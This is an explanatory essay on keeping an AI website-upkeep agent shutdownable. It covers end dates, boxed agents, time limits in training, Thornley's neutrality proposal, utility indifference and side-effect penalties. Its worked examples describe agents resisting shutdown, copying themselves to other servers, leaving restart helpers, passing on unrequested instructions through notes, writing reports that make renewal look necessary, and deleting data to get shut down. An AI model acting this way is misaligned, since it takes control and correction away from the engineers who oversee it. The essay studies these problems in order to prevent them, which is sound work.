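A set point changes how the agent scores the site's condition, but the agent's job still has no end. The company could instead replace "Keep the booking website available" with "Keep the booking website available until Friday at five, then send a report and stop." On Friday, an engineer would read the report and decide whether to give the agent another week.

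An agent whose goal really covers only the current week has much less to protect. If an engineer shuts it down on Monday night, it loses at most four good days, however patient it is, while a patient agent with a standing goal can lose 999. The agent with the weekly goal also has little use for a large reserve or a drastic improvement, since halving a daily hazard of 0.001 raises the chance of an unbroken week by only 0.0035.

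### Bounded tasks and services

Arbital's entry on tasks, now on LessWrong, defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by optimizing a limited part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. Giving an agent an upkeep goal that ends on Friday limits only the time.

A companion entry on the Alignment Forum describes an advanced AI that follows a series of human orders, each limited in this way. Bostrom calls such a system a genie, as opposed to a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals on its own. A genie might be easier to make safe, partly because it can ask its users about unclear points before and during a task. Its users also have less to explain. Describing how to cure cancer without killing the patients is hard, but probably easier than describing everything people value. The main concern raised in the entry is moral hazard, since each new order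 gives users another chance to misuse the system.

Even when an agent's task ends, processes inside the agent may continue. Arbital gives the example of a subprocess that tries to maximize memory efficiency. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Limited AGI*, adds that greater capability is useful in so many parts of a system that designers would have to counteract the tendency towards it in many places.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that developers can automate almost any kind of work with AI services instead of a single general agent. An AI service, in a short definition on LessWrong, delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler points out that software developers already bound their objectives in four respects, which the company could fill in for the website agent as follows:

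- Purpose: the site accepts bookings until Friday at five.
- Scope of action: the booking server and its settings.
- Resources: the credit in the account on Monday.
- Permissible side effects: short restarts at night, and no changes to other teams' systems.

Drexler's main example of a bounded service is machine translation. A translation system may draw on wide knowledge of chemistry and history, but it still only translates. Upkeep is harder to bound because each job the website agent does changes the servers that its next job starts from. A series of bounded jobs could therefore add up to something like a standing goal. Drexler acknowledges a general form of this problem in his report, writing that the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour need further study.

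### What an end date leaves open

The end date limits how long the agent works, but not how long its changes last. If the agent moves the reporting team's report to Sundays on Tuesday, the report will still run on Sundays after the job ends. The agent could also start a helper that looks after the site from Friday onwards. Similarly, when Mickey tells Arbital's broomstick to fill the cauldron before 1 p.m., nothing in that goal prevents the broomstick from doing damage after 1 p.m. The company would need a handover in which the agent lists its changes, and a separate program that withdraws the agent's passwords and stops any process the agent started.

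The agent may also keep working because it isn't certain that the deadline has passed. Suppose the clock shows five past five, and the agent thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the clock is fast. If it maximizes the chance of a good week and faces no penalty for effort, one more check of the server is still worth making. Current agents can also misjudge how long they have been working. *Why can't agents tell the time?* (2026), a post on the developer's blog PHP Boy Scout, describes an agent with a 90-minute limit that reported having used about fifty minutes when it had used four. A program outside the agent should therefore keep the time and end the job.

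An agent can pass on concern for the site through the notes it leaves for next week's agent. "The disk will be full by the 20th" is a useful fact, but "Don't let anyone take the site down before the holidays" is an instruction that nobody at the company gave. If next week's agent follows that instruction and copies it into its own notes, the series of agents pursues a goal that lasts well beyond any one week's task.

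Finally, renewal may become automatic. If the company renews the job on 98 percent of Fridays, the job lasts 50 weeks on average. An agent that had learned the goal "keep the site up" and treated Friday as just another day would value the future about as much as an agent with a standing goal and a daily discount factor of 0.997. It would also have a reason to write reports that make renewal look necessary. The engineer may get used to good reports and start approving most of them unread. If the engineer properly examines only one report in 20, the agent works for an average of 20 weeks between real reviews.

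### An agent in a sealed room

Time limits have the strongest theoretical support when the agent can't affect the outside world until its job is over. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes such an agent, which runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and every remaining step gets a reward of 0. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it.

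The argument for safety has four steps:

1. The agent chooses its actions only to maximize reward in the current episode.
2. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode.
3. By then, the operator has already given all the rewards for that episode.
4. So no influence over the outside world can help the agent get more reward.

An ordinary maximizer might seek money, allies or control over the people who reward it. The boxed agent has no use for these outside the room, even if it is intelligent enough to work out how to get them.

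The fourth step holds only if the agent believes the first three, and Cohen and colleagues found a reason it might not. The computer stores the rewards in its memory, and the agent might suppose that the stored number counts rather than the number the operator typed. It could then try to trick the operator into starting a process outside that later changes the memory. If nobody has tampered with the memory before, past experience fits both beliefs equally well.

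Cohen and colleagues address this by making the agent favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model that tracks how the outside world responds to the agent's actions should need more memory than one that tracks only the room. They prove that if the penalty on memory is severe enough, the agent will, with high probability, eventually use only models in which influencing the outside world is useless. They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes takes over.

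The proofs assume that the room is sealed and that nobody tampers with the computer. They also assume that the true model of the world is among those the agent considers. This makes the design far too demanding to run, because the agent would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives. Finally, they assume that every sufficiently accurate model in which outside influence is useful needs more memory than the true one. Some evidence supports a loose form of this last assumption. Among the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard, those built for larger environments used more memory. Even if all the assumptions hold, the safety result applies only in the long run, and Cohen and colleagues have only informal arguments about how the agent behaves before that. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) gives the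 same argument and again describes the design as "not remotely tractable".

The second step fails for ordinary upkeep because the website agent has to restart servers, change settings and respond to customers' traffic during the episode, and its reward depends on the results. Wider access gained on Tuesday can help it on Wednesday. The Friday deadline removes only its reasons to seek influence that would help it after Friday.

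The company could stay closer to the sealed room by having the agent only write repair plans. An engineer would score each plan before anyone carried it out, so the agent's reward couldn't depend on what happened to the site. The agent would then have a reason to write plans that look correct to the engineer, even if they aren't. Cohen and colleagues accept this weakness because people can discover a bad answer and learn from it. The company would also need an engineer awake at night to score plans, which it may have bought the agent to avoid.

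### How training decides whether the end is real

Writing "until Friday" in the instruction doesn't ensure that a trained agent treats Friday as the end. For a reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards by trial and error, whether it does depends on a detail of the training program.

Many reinforcement learners keep an estimate V(s) of the discounted reward still to come from each state s. After each step they adjust it towards a target, using the reward r they have just received and the new state s′:

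target = r + γV(s′)

If the process has really ended, no reward is left to come, and the target is just r. But trainers often cut training into short episodes for convenience, so that the agent starts from many different situations, and they must then choose which target to use when time runs out. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows that this choice determines which task the agent learns.

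Suppose the website agent trains in seven-day episodes, with one point for each good day and a γ of 0.99, and the site never fails while the agent is running. If the trainers treat the timeout as a true end, the last day has a target of 1. An endless series of good days is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so if they estimate the value beyond the timeout, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.

The agent also needs to know how much time is left. Without a clock, every day with the site up looks the same to it, and the timeout seems to come at random, with a one-in-seven chance each day. The estimate then settles at 6.6, the solution to V = 1 + 0.99 × (6/7) × V. The table shows how many discounted good days the agent expects, which is also what it expects to lose if someone shuts it down and the site fails without it.

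| Days left | True end, with a clock | True end, without a clock | Value estimated beyond the timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.8 | 6.6 | 100 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 6.6 | 100 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 100 |

Only the agent with both a true end and a clock has less to lose as Friday approaches. Without the clock, the agent has less at stake than with a standing goal, but never gets closer to finishing. The agent's patience, γ, also matters little when the end is real. Raising γ to 0.999 increases the first figure in the table only from 6.8 to 7.0, but increases the estimates in the last column from 100 to 1,000.

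Pardo and colleagues found such differences in behaviour in a small grid world. One corner was worth 50 points and another 20, each move lost the agent one point, and every episode ended after three steps. An agent that knew the remaining time went to the nearest goal if it could get there, and otherwise stayed where it was. An agent trained to estimate value beyond the timeout always headed for the 50 points, even from cells too far away to reach them in three steps.

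Pardo and colleagues found an even clearer contrast with a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for hopping forwards. When episodes lasted 300 steps and the robot's input included the number left, it learned to throw itself forwards just before the end, in what they call a "photo finish", and would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. When training instead took into account the estimated reward after the timeout, the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps, even though its training episodes lasted only 200. Short training episodes therefore don't show that an agent has learned a short task.

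The photo finish also shows that if the company makes the end real, the agent has no reason to care about what happens afterward. In another example from the same paper, an agent can jump once for a reward of 1 but loses a point on every step after that, so its best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump. A website agent with a true end has the same reason to skip Friday's disk clean-up and leave next week's agent with a full disk. To prevent this, the company might well estimate value beyond the timeout, which teaches the agent to look after next week too. But that would train the agent for a standing goal, even though its instructions are weekly.

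As a compromise, the company could add a fixed bonus of five points if an engineer finds the site in good condition on Friday, with free disk space and a full list of changes. The bonus would outweigh the small gain from skipping the clean-up. If the agent were shut down during the week, it would lose at most 12 points, even with a γ close to 1, because the bonus doesn't grow with γ as an estimate of endless future reward does. The agent could still neglect anything the engineer doesn't inspect.

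All these experiments used simple simulated worlds, so it is an inference that a language model trained for upkeep would show the same pattern. Its trainers still face the same question of whether later runs add anything to the reward for the current one.

### How always-on agents run

Commercial agents in 2026 already work in short stretches, even when they appear to be always on duty. Anthropic's guide *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains that such an agent spends most of its time asleep. An event wakes it, it completes a task, saves some information about what happened and goes back to sleep. Each stretch of work is called a run and takes place in a session, which is the transcript of the agent's messages and tool calls.

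The guide lists five components around the agent: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. The inbox is a persistent list of events, usually in a database. One program adds events, and another takes them off and starts agent runs. If each event source called the agent directly, two simultaneous alarms could start competing runs, and a crash could lose an alarm.

Cloudflare hosts long-running agents, and its documentation, *Long-running agents*, describes them as "durable identities, not always-on processes". Stored data and schedules survive while the agent sleeps, but anything held only in working memory may disappear. Some developers move the lasting parts out of the agent entirely. In veelenga's design, described in *Autonomous agents that sleep*, an ordinary program called the controller tracks all pending work and calls the agent for one turn at a time.

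Other designs let the agent choose when it next wakes up. *Day 23｜排程與看門狗* (sepher, 2026), a developer's post in Chinese, describes a loop in the coding tool Claude Code in which the agent can set its next wake-up 60 to 3,600 seconds ahead. sepher warns that if the session dies, the timer is lost too and nobody notices that the agent hasn't woken up, and therefore wants a separate program to do the scheduling.

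This is good advice for reliability, but it has a mixed effect on expiry. An agent that can't schedule its own runs can't extend its own job. But if the schedule is kept outside the agent, stopping the agent doesn't stop the job. The schedule will start a new run an hour later, so the company has to cancel the schedule as well.

Laude Institute's *Headlong* (2026), an experimental system built with MIT, runs continuously, without sleeping. A loop keeps asking a language model to choose its next thought based on its previous ones. A message from a person enters this stream of thoughts as an observation instead of starting a run, and the agent decides whether to reply. The agent also chooses its own projects. On its first day, the institute's shared agent sent a team member an unrequested audit of eight neglected code branches.

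A company could still give this agent a deadline, but it would have no gap between runs to review the agent's work or withdraw its access. The agent can also inspect and modify any part of its own program, so a deadline stored there might not last. The institute tells users to cap the agent's spending and run it in a sandbox (an environment closed off from their other systems), neither of which depends on the agent's cooperation.

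### Which links recreate the standing goal

An agent can work in short runs and still have a long job. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, defines always-on agents by what they carry over from earlier work, whether or not they run continuously. If an agent forgets everything after each task, a designer can check that the current prompt is clean and the current actions are authorised. Ding and colleagues argue that this check is no longer enough once stored information can authorise later actions.

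The website still has to stay up after Friday, so some part of the company's system must have the standing job. It is probably safest to give that job to a simple monitoring program that tests the site every minute and puts an event in the inbox when a test fails. The agent then gets the task "The site is down. Bring it back within the hour, or report that you can't." The rover design by Harland and colleagues had the same structure, with a maintenance goal that only monitored the battery and triggered achievement goals. This leaves the standing job with a program that can't resist shutdown or collect servers because it can't plan, while the agent, which can plan, gets only a task that ends.

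This division of labour fails if the agent gets the standing goal back some other way, most directly through the prompt. If every run begins with "You are responsible for keeping the booking website available", the agent has a standing goal each time, even with no memory of earlier runs. The prompt should instead describe the present task.

An agent that can set timers without approval can renew its own job by scheduling another run at the end of each one. Messages from its outbox could have the same effect if they can return to its inbox as new events, for example when the agent emails an address it also monitors. The company could block this by recording who caused each event and refusing to start a run for any event the agent caused itself.

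Permissions can outlast their purpose, as the engineer's password did. Passwords that expire at the end of each run would prevent this, though the engineer would have to approve access more often.

Memory is the hardest connection between runs to remove, because without it the agent would have to diagnose the same fault every night. Ding and colleagues propose classifying each stored item as evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act. The company could let evidence pass freely between runs and require a person's approval for the rest. The agent could then pass on "The nightly report blocked the database at 3 a.m." freely, but would need approval to pass on "Stop the report at 3 a.m." This filter only reduces the problem, because a clever agent can still influence later runs by choosing which facts to record. Research offers limited help, since Ding and colleagues found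 that it focuses more on storing and retrieving information than on controlling it or giving it up.

Renewal limits the agent only if the job ends when nobody acts. A job that renews every Friday unless someone objects is effectively a standing goal. But if renewal requires a person, the site may lose its agent whenever that person is ill or on holiday, and the company will be tempted to automate the approval. It could reduce that pressure by having a basic restart script take over when the agent's job expires. The script would handle common crashes, and the monitor would send anything else to an engineer.

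## Goals that leave the agent willing to be shut down

An agent whose job ends on Friday has less to lose from a shutdown the Monday before than an agent with a standing goal, but it still has something to lose. Some researchers have tried to design goals that give an agent no reason to care whether it is shut down. If such a goal worked, the company could keep its standing instruction and still stop the agent at any time.

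In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) sets three requirements for an agent: it must shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, it must not try to prevent or cause the button being pressed, and it must otherwise pursue its goals competently. The third requirement makes the problem hard, because an agent that does no useful work can easily meet the first two.

### Three theorems

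Thornley's first theorem is about an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to stop people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it. The agent tries to prevent the press if it prefers to keep running and tries to cause it if it prefers to be off. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and has no objection to interfering with the button in itself.

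The company therefore wants an agent with no preference between early and late shutdown, but the second theorem shows that this is rare if the agent's preferences are complete. If an agent with complete preferences prefers neither of two options, it is indifferent between them, and a small improvement to either one makes it prefer that one. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts and always prefers more facts to fewer. It can shut down early or late, having found zero to five facts in either case. If it is indifferent between three facts with an early shutdown and two with a late one, it must prefer three facts with a late shutdown to three with an early one. This means it can be indifferent between each early outcome and at most one late outcome. Of the 36 possible pairs, at most 6 leave the agent without a preference, and the rest give it a reason to interfere with the button.

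The third theorem concerns patience. Suppose the agent would rather find 101 facts in the next period than 50 in this one, and treats being off as finding nothing. It will give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding 101 later. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up. Thornley considers training impatient agents instead, but points out that impatience makes them less useful. The remaining question is whether people can ensure that the agent would have to give up more to prevent shutdown than it is willing to.

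### Why upkeep sharpens the trade-off

Upkeep needs patience because neglect often causes damage months later. Suppose the website agent can take the site offline for an hour today to prevent a day-long outage in the future. If the outage is 30 days away, the agent needs a discount factor of at least 0.90 for this to be worthwhile. At 0.90, it would give up about 9 good days to avoid a permanent shutdown tonight, assuming the site fails without it. If the outage is a year away, the agent needs a discount factor of at least 0.991, and would give up about 114 good days. A standing goal doesn't limit the loss from shutdown the way a finite job, such as moving the site to a new server, would.

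The company could try to train the agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown. Thornley doubts that this would be reliable, because an agent can interfere in many ways. It might block the button, argue misleadingly against pressing it, build a decoy or ask another agent for help. Training against each of these may teach the agent to avoid those specific tricks rather than interference in general. The aversion may also be too weak to stop the agent from interfering when it has an unusually good opportunity.

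Thorstad replies that the company needs this special training only if the agent is otherwise inclined to ignore people's requests. An agent that cares what people want already distinguishes avoiding a shutdown nobody has requested from defying an explicit order. This is a fair objection to assuming that agents resist shutdown by default, but a company unsure how much its agent cares about orders would still want a second safeguard.

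### No preference between different lengths

Thornley's companion paper, *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*, proposes giving agents incomplete preferences. People's preferences are often incomplete. Someone may be unable to choose between a career as an accountant and one as a clown, and an extra dollar of salary for the clown wouldn't settle it. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and wants agents to have such gaps about when they shut down.

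The proposal uses the term "trajectory" for a possible course of events up to the agent's shutdown. It has four steps:

1. The agent has ordinary preferences between trajectories of the same length. For example, it prefers 29 good days out of 30 to 28 out of 30.
2. It has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, however good or bad either one is.
3. It therefore won't give up anything it values just to make one length more likely than another.
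4. Interfering with a shutdown takes time, money or computing power that the agent could have used for its work. So it doesn't interfere.

The third step assumes that a competent agent won't use resources to change the odds between outcomes if it has no preference between them. This is plausible, because a person with no preference between two prizes wouldn't pay to rig the draw. Agents that follow this rule are called neutral.

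Suppose the company plans to shut the website agent down after 30 days, but it might run for 365. The agent can make the longer period much more likely by arguing with the engineers and copying itself to another server. Doing so leaves it less time for maintenance, so the site has more bad days whether the agent runs for 30 days or 365.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a 30-day trajectory | 90% | 10% |
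| Chance of a 365-day trajectory | 10% | 90% |
| Good days if it lasts 30 days | 29 | 28 |
| Good days if it lasts 365 days | 360 | 358 |
| Expected good days overall | 62.1 | 325.0 |

An agent that maximizes expected good days resists shutdown, because resisting gives the higher expected total in the last row. A neutral agent compares the two choices at each length. Resisting gives 28 good days instead of 29 at the shorter length and 358 instead of 360 at the longer one, so the neutral agent allows the shutdown.

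The agent has no preference between running for different lengths of time, so if one choice guaranteed 30 days and the other guaranteed 365, it would choose at random whether to resist shutdown. With real shutdowns, both choices usually leave some chance of each length, so the agent can compare the choices at each length separately.

### Patience without resistance

Comparing the options at each possible run length doesn't always settle what the agent should do. Suppose adding storage takes the site offline for a day this month but prevents several outages later in the year. Adding it is worse if the agent runs for 30 days (29 good days instead of 30) but better if it runs for 365 (364 instead of 360).

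An extended version of the proposal gives each length a fixed weight, w. The agent then maximizes

w₃₀ × (expected good days, given 30 days) + w₃₆₅ × (expected good days, given 365 days)

With equal weights, the storage is worthwhile because the agent gains four days at one length and loses one day at the other. It isn't worthwhile if the length with the loss has a weight of 0.9 and the other has 0.1. The formula doesn't include the actual chance of each length, so the agent can't raise its score just by making a late shutdown more likely.

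This is how the proposal avoids the trade-off in the third theorem. The company could choose weights as if the agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being shut down each day. The agent would then plan its upkeep about as far ahead as one with a discount factor of 0.999, but it wouldn't give up even one good hour to postpone its shutdown. However, applying the formula to a standing goal is an inference. If there is no latest possible shutdown date, the weights must also fall quickly enough to keep the total finite.

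### What a neutral agent may still do

A neutral agent can block its shutdown by accident. Suppose a stricter login policy would keep out attackers but also lock out the only engineer who can press the shutdown button. If the policy raises the number of good days at both lengths, the agent adopts it. Such a coincidence may be rare for an agent that makes paperclips, but protecting a website often means limiting who can control it. The company should therefore have several ways to send the shutdown signal, including some that don't depend on anything the agent maintains.

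The agent still has to protect itself against crashes, so the proposal defines a trajectory's length by when the agent receives a specific shutdown signal. If the agent crashes on day 10 but no signal arrives until day 30, the trajectory lasts 30 days and the agent is not running for the last 20, so preventing the crash is worth some effort. By the same definition, an engineer who cuts the power without sending the signal causes a crash, which the agent also has a reason to guard against.

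Neutral agents can also be reckless. Suppose taking over the reporting team's database would add half a good day to a 30-day trajectory and four good days to a 365-day one, but the company would almost certainly shut the agent down for it. A neutral agent takes the database anyway, because it ignores the greater chance of an early shutdown. The company can't keep such an agent within its scope by threatening to shut it down, so it has to make the agent value staying within scope at every trajectory length. If the company gets this wrong the first time, it can still shut the agent down and retrain it, provided the agent really is neutral.

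### Training agents to be neutral

The training method makes one change to ordinary reinforcement learning, which is to reduce the reward when an agent keeps choosing the same length. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced it with simple agents that collect coins in small grid worlds. Each world has a default shutdown time and a button that delays it. The agent plays many rounds in the same world, and in round i the reward for a coin worth c is

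λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, k is the number of possible lengths, n is how often the agent has already chosen its present length, and m is the most it could collect at that length. Dividing by m keeps a long trajectory from earning more just because it has more coins.

Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the longer of two lengths three times and the shorter one once. In the fifth round, c/m is multiplied by 0.9 if the agent chooses the long one and by 1.11 if it chooses the short one. The agent would do best by alternating, but it can't observe or remember its earlier choices. It therefore learns to choose between the lengths at random and to collect as many coins as it can at whichever length it chooses.

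Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained more complex agents and tested them in worlds they hadn't seen. The share of available coins these agents collected at their chosen length was 11 or 18 percent higher than for ordinarily trained agents, depending on the learning method. They scored about 0.75, equivalent to a 79 to 21 split, on a measure of randomness that reaches 1 for an even split between two lengths. The ordinary agents did better in the training worlds, so random choice may have helped the others by preventing them from memorizing those worlds.

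*Towards shutdownable agents*, a later write-up on LessWrong, reports experiments with two small language models. The models trained on 2,048 prompts, each offering a good and a bad short trajectory and a good and a bad long one. The test used 500 different prompts, in which the model could make a late shutdown more likely by accepting a lower score at every trajectory length. Doing so always raised the expected score overall, as resisting shutdown does in the website example. The table shows results before and after training.

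| Measure | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of choosing a long trajectory | 99.5% → 48.7% | 78.9% → 50.2% |
| Average chance of influencing shutdown | 62.0% → 29.7% | 41.8% → 22.7% |
| Prompts where influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice | 59.4% → 0.6% | 53.0% → 0.0% |

The training never covered the choice in the last two rows, so the models generalized from choosing between lengths to not giving anything up for a longer one. Extra randomness alone can't explain this, because it would have raised Llama's average chance of influencing shutdown towards 50 percent, but the chance fell.

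The results are still far from a guarantee. If Qwen's choices were drawn from these probabilities, it would accept a penalty to influence its shutdown about three times in ten. When influencing shutdown carried no penalty, Qwen was close to indifferent, so a company would need to make sure that interference always carries one for its agent. Llama overcorrected and became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score at every length. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model was told explicitly that it could influence a human overseer, and training reduced how often it did so from 91 to 47 percent.

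These models chose from lists of options with stated scores and had no tools or ongoing job to look after. A standing goal would also be harder to train for, because nobody can replay years of upkeep 32 times, as these experiments did with each short task. A trainer would have to use short or simulated jobs and hope that the agent stayed neutral over much longer ones. The write-up suggests that neutrality may be easier to teach reliably than full obedience, because a trainer can easily see which length an agent chose, but it reports no test of this.

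### Does neutrality cost too much?

Thorstad argues that the method makes agents worse at their work. In one grid world he discusses, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, even if the distant coin is worth far more than the near one. It can therefore collect far less value and still get a perfect score for usefulness, because that score compares its result only with what was possible in a game of the length it chose. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

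Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will be better off not paying their taxes whether or not they go to jail. This person's mistake is ignoring that paying makes jail less likely. The comparison isn't exact, because the tax dodger wants to stay out of jail, while a neutral agent has no preference for a longer trajectory. The agent therefore isn't making a mistake by its own preferences, but a company that wanted it to collect the second coin still doesn't get that coin.

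How much a company loses by using a neutral agent for upkeep depends on who decides how long the agent runs. If the company decides, it loses little, because it doesn't want the agent to extend its own job. It loses more if the agent has to act to stay in service. Suppose the agent must renew its own software licence, and the system sends it a shutdown signal if the licence lapses. A neutral agent won't sacrifice any upkeep to renew the licence, so the company would have to handle the renewal itself.

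Whether the training is worth this drawback also depends on how likely the agent is to resist shutdown without it. *SURVAIVAL* found large differences between the models it tested, so the answer may vary between agents.

### Compensation for being switched off

An older proposal, utility indifference, keeps the agent's preferences complete. Stuart Armstrong suggested adding a correcting term to the agent's utility so that being shut down is always worth as much as continuing. If the website agent expects 999 more good days, the term adds 999 to its utility when someone presses the shutdown button. The agent therefore gains nothing by preventing or causing the press.

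The compensation has to be accurate, which is harder when a lot is at stake. If it is off by 1 percent, the patient agent can gain about ten good days, by resisting shutdown if the compensation is too low or by getting itself switched off if it is too high. The same percentage error matters much less for an agent about to finish a finite task, because that agent needs hardly any compensation.

An accurate correction also makes the agent plan as if nobody will ever press the shutdown button, because shutdown never changes its score. If a repair happens to break the connection that carries the shutdown signal, the agent has no reason to restore it. It may also start a three-year improvement the day before it is due to be switched off. Thornley sees some promise in the approach, but cites earlier work by Soares and colleagues on ways these agents fail to remain shutdownable.

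### Shutdown as the goal

The opposite approach is to make shutdown the agent's best outcome. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a simple version from 2016, in which shutdown has a reward of zero and every other state has a negative reward. An agent that understands its situation then shuts itself down as soon as it can. This is fairly safe, but the agent does no work.

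Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose giving an agent shutdown as its only final goal and arranging for it to reach that goal by doing useful work. This suits a task that ends, since the company can switch the agent off when the task is complete. A standing goal is never complete, so the company would have to promise a shutdown after, say, a week of good service and then start another agent, which amounts to splitting the job into tasks.

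The main risk is that the agent finds a quicker way to be shut down. Thornley points out that it could do this by deliberately behaving in ways people won't like. Suppose the company has promised to switch the website agent off in five days, but would do so tonight if the agent deleted the database. With a daily discount factor of 0.9, the agent values a shutdown in five days 59% as much as a shutdown tonight. Even a very patient agent would slightly prefer tonight, unless it also cared about the database.

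Goldstein and Robinson argue that the proposal can overcome this problem. They also suggest that the agent's wish to be off could work as a tripwire. If the agent became able to escape its controls, it would use that ability to switch itself off, and people would learn of the danger before it did anything worse. This is an advantage over an agent that would use the same ability to stay on, but it is less reassuring for a company whose agent can most easily get switched off by damaging the website. The company could give the agent a harmless way to shut itself down, but if it were too easy, the agent would use it at once and leave the site unattended.

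### What keeps running after the shutdown

All three designs concern the agent's own shutdown, but none ensures that everything the agent has started will stop too. Suppose the website agent has set up a script that restarts crashed programs, a helper that watches for attackers and a timer for the agent's next run. If the engineer presses the button and the script treats the shutdown as a crash, it may restart the agent within a minute.

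A neutral agent creates helpers whenever they improve its results at every length. In a comment on *Towards shutdownable agents*, a defender of the proposal grants that neutrality alone gives no guarantee here but offers two reasons for optimism. First, an agent can easily make exact copies of itself, which would also be neutral, whereas building a capable helper that isn't neutral would probably require a training process that people could notice. Second, a neutral agent won't sacrifice anything to hide its helpers to avoid an early shutdown. These reasons apply less well to the restart script, which needs no training and has no preferences. Even if the agent doesn't hide the script, the engineer still has to know it exists.

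A neutral agent can also have a reason to build a helper that resists shutdown. Suppose a forecast on day 20 will show whether the rest of the year will be easy or hard, with equal probability. A 365-day trajectory has 360 good days in an easy year and 300 in a hard one, while a 30-day trajectory has 29 in either case. Normally the agent has a 10 percent chance of lasting 365 days whatever the forecast, so 365-day trajectories average 330 good days. A helper script that interferes with shutdown only after a good forecast could raise that chance to 90 percent in easy years. Most 365-day trajectories would then fall in easy years, and their average would rise to 354 good days.

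If building the script takes away one good day at both lengths, the averages are 28 and 353 instead of 29 and 330, so an agent that weights the two lengths equally builds it. Once the forecast has arrived, the same agent wouldn't give up good days to resist a shutdown, but by then the script resists for it. The company can discourage this by making such scripts harder to build. The agent has no reason to spend effort concealing a script, but the company has to look for scripts before the shutdown.

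An agent with utility indifference has even less reason to make sure its helpers stop too, because it is compensated for its own shutdown and gains nothing by stopping them. A shutdown-seeking agent that wanted to stay off would probably remove the restart script, but it has no reason to stop the helper that watches for attackers.

As with an end date, the company has to arrange the clean-up itself. It could run everything the agent starts under one account and have the shutdown button close that account. Helpers on outside servers would keep running, so the account should also be unable to rent outside servers.

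## Training agents to do no more than the goal needs

Cleaning up after a shutdown is easier if the agent has changed little in the first place. Trainers can encourage restraint with a side-effect penalty, which takes away points for changes the goal didn't need. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward for each step as

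r − β × d(s; s′)

where r is the reward for the goal, s is the state after the agent's action, s′ is a baseline state to compare it with, d is the size of the difference, and β sets how heavily the difference counts. With a suitable β, an agent that has to cross a room walks around a vase, because breaking it would save only a moment. An agent that has to make an omelette still breaks the eggs, because it can't make one otherwise. A ban on all irreversible steps would have ruled out the omelette too.

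### Measuring a change

Krakovna and colleagues measure change by what the agent can no longer bring about. Let R(s; x) be 1 if the agent is already in state x, 0 if it can never get there from s, and something in between if getting there takes time. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states x:

d(s; s′) = average of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Suppose the company's servers have 1,000 possible states, and we ignore how long it takes to move between them. If the agent deletes one old backup and makes 10 states unreachable, d is 0.01. If it deletes every backup and makes 600 unreachable, d is 0.6. A cruder measure that checks only whether the agent can return to the baseline state gives 1 in both cases, so an agent that had deleted one backup would have no reason to keep the rest.

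Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, uses a set of auxiliary goals instead. The agent earns nothing for these goals, which serve only to detect changes. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent could collect if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The agent's reward is

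R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)

where R is the reward for the real goal, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ is the weight of the penalty. One auxiliary goal for the website agent might be to finish the reporting team's report by 4 a.m. every day. Moving the report to Sundays would make that goal harder to reach, so it would bring a penalty. Turner and colleagues didn't even need relevant goals. They generated the auxiliary goals at random, and in one test five of them were enough to prevent the side effect.

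The AUP penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, so it discourages an agent from collecting passwords it doesn't need. It also discourages the agent from avoiding shutdown, since staying on lets it do more.

Turner and colleagues tried several versions in five small grid worlds. In four of them, the agent had to reach a goal without wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch or stopping a pallet on its way to someone. In the fifth, it had to take a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke.

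| Agent | Harmful behaviour that remained |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Wedged the crate, bumped into the person, disabled the off-switch |
| Full AUP, with planning | None |
| AUP that ignores gains in ability | Disabled the off-switch |
| AUP without planning | Disabled the off-switch |
| AUP compared with the starting state | Disabled the off-switch, stopped the pallet |
| AUP compared with never having acted | Put the vase back on the belt |
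| Relative reachability, compared with never having acted | Disabled the off-switch, put the vase back on the belt |

In his thesis, Turner reports that AUP also works, without making the agent worse at its task, in more complex worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. All these tasks were short, however, and the last rows of the table show how much the results depend on the baseline, which is harder to choose when the goal is a standing one.

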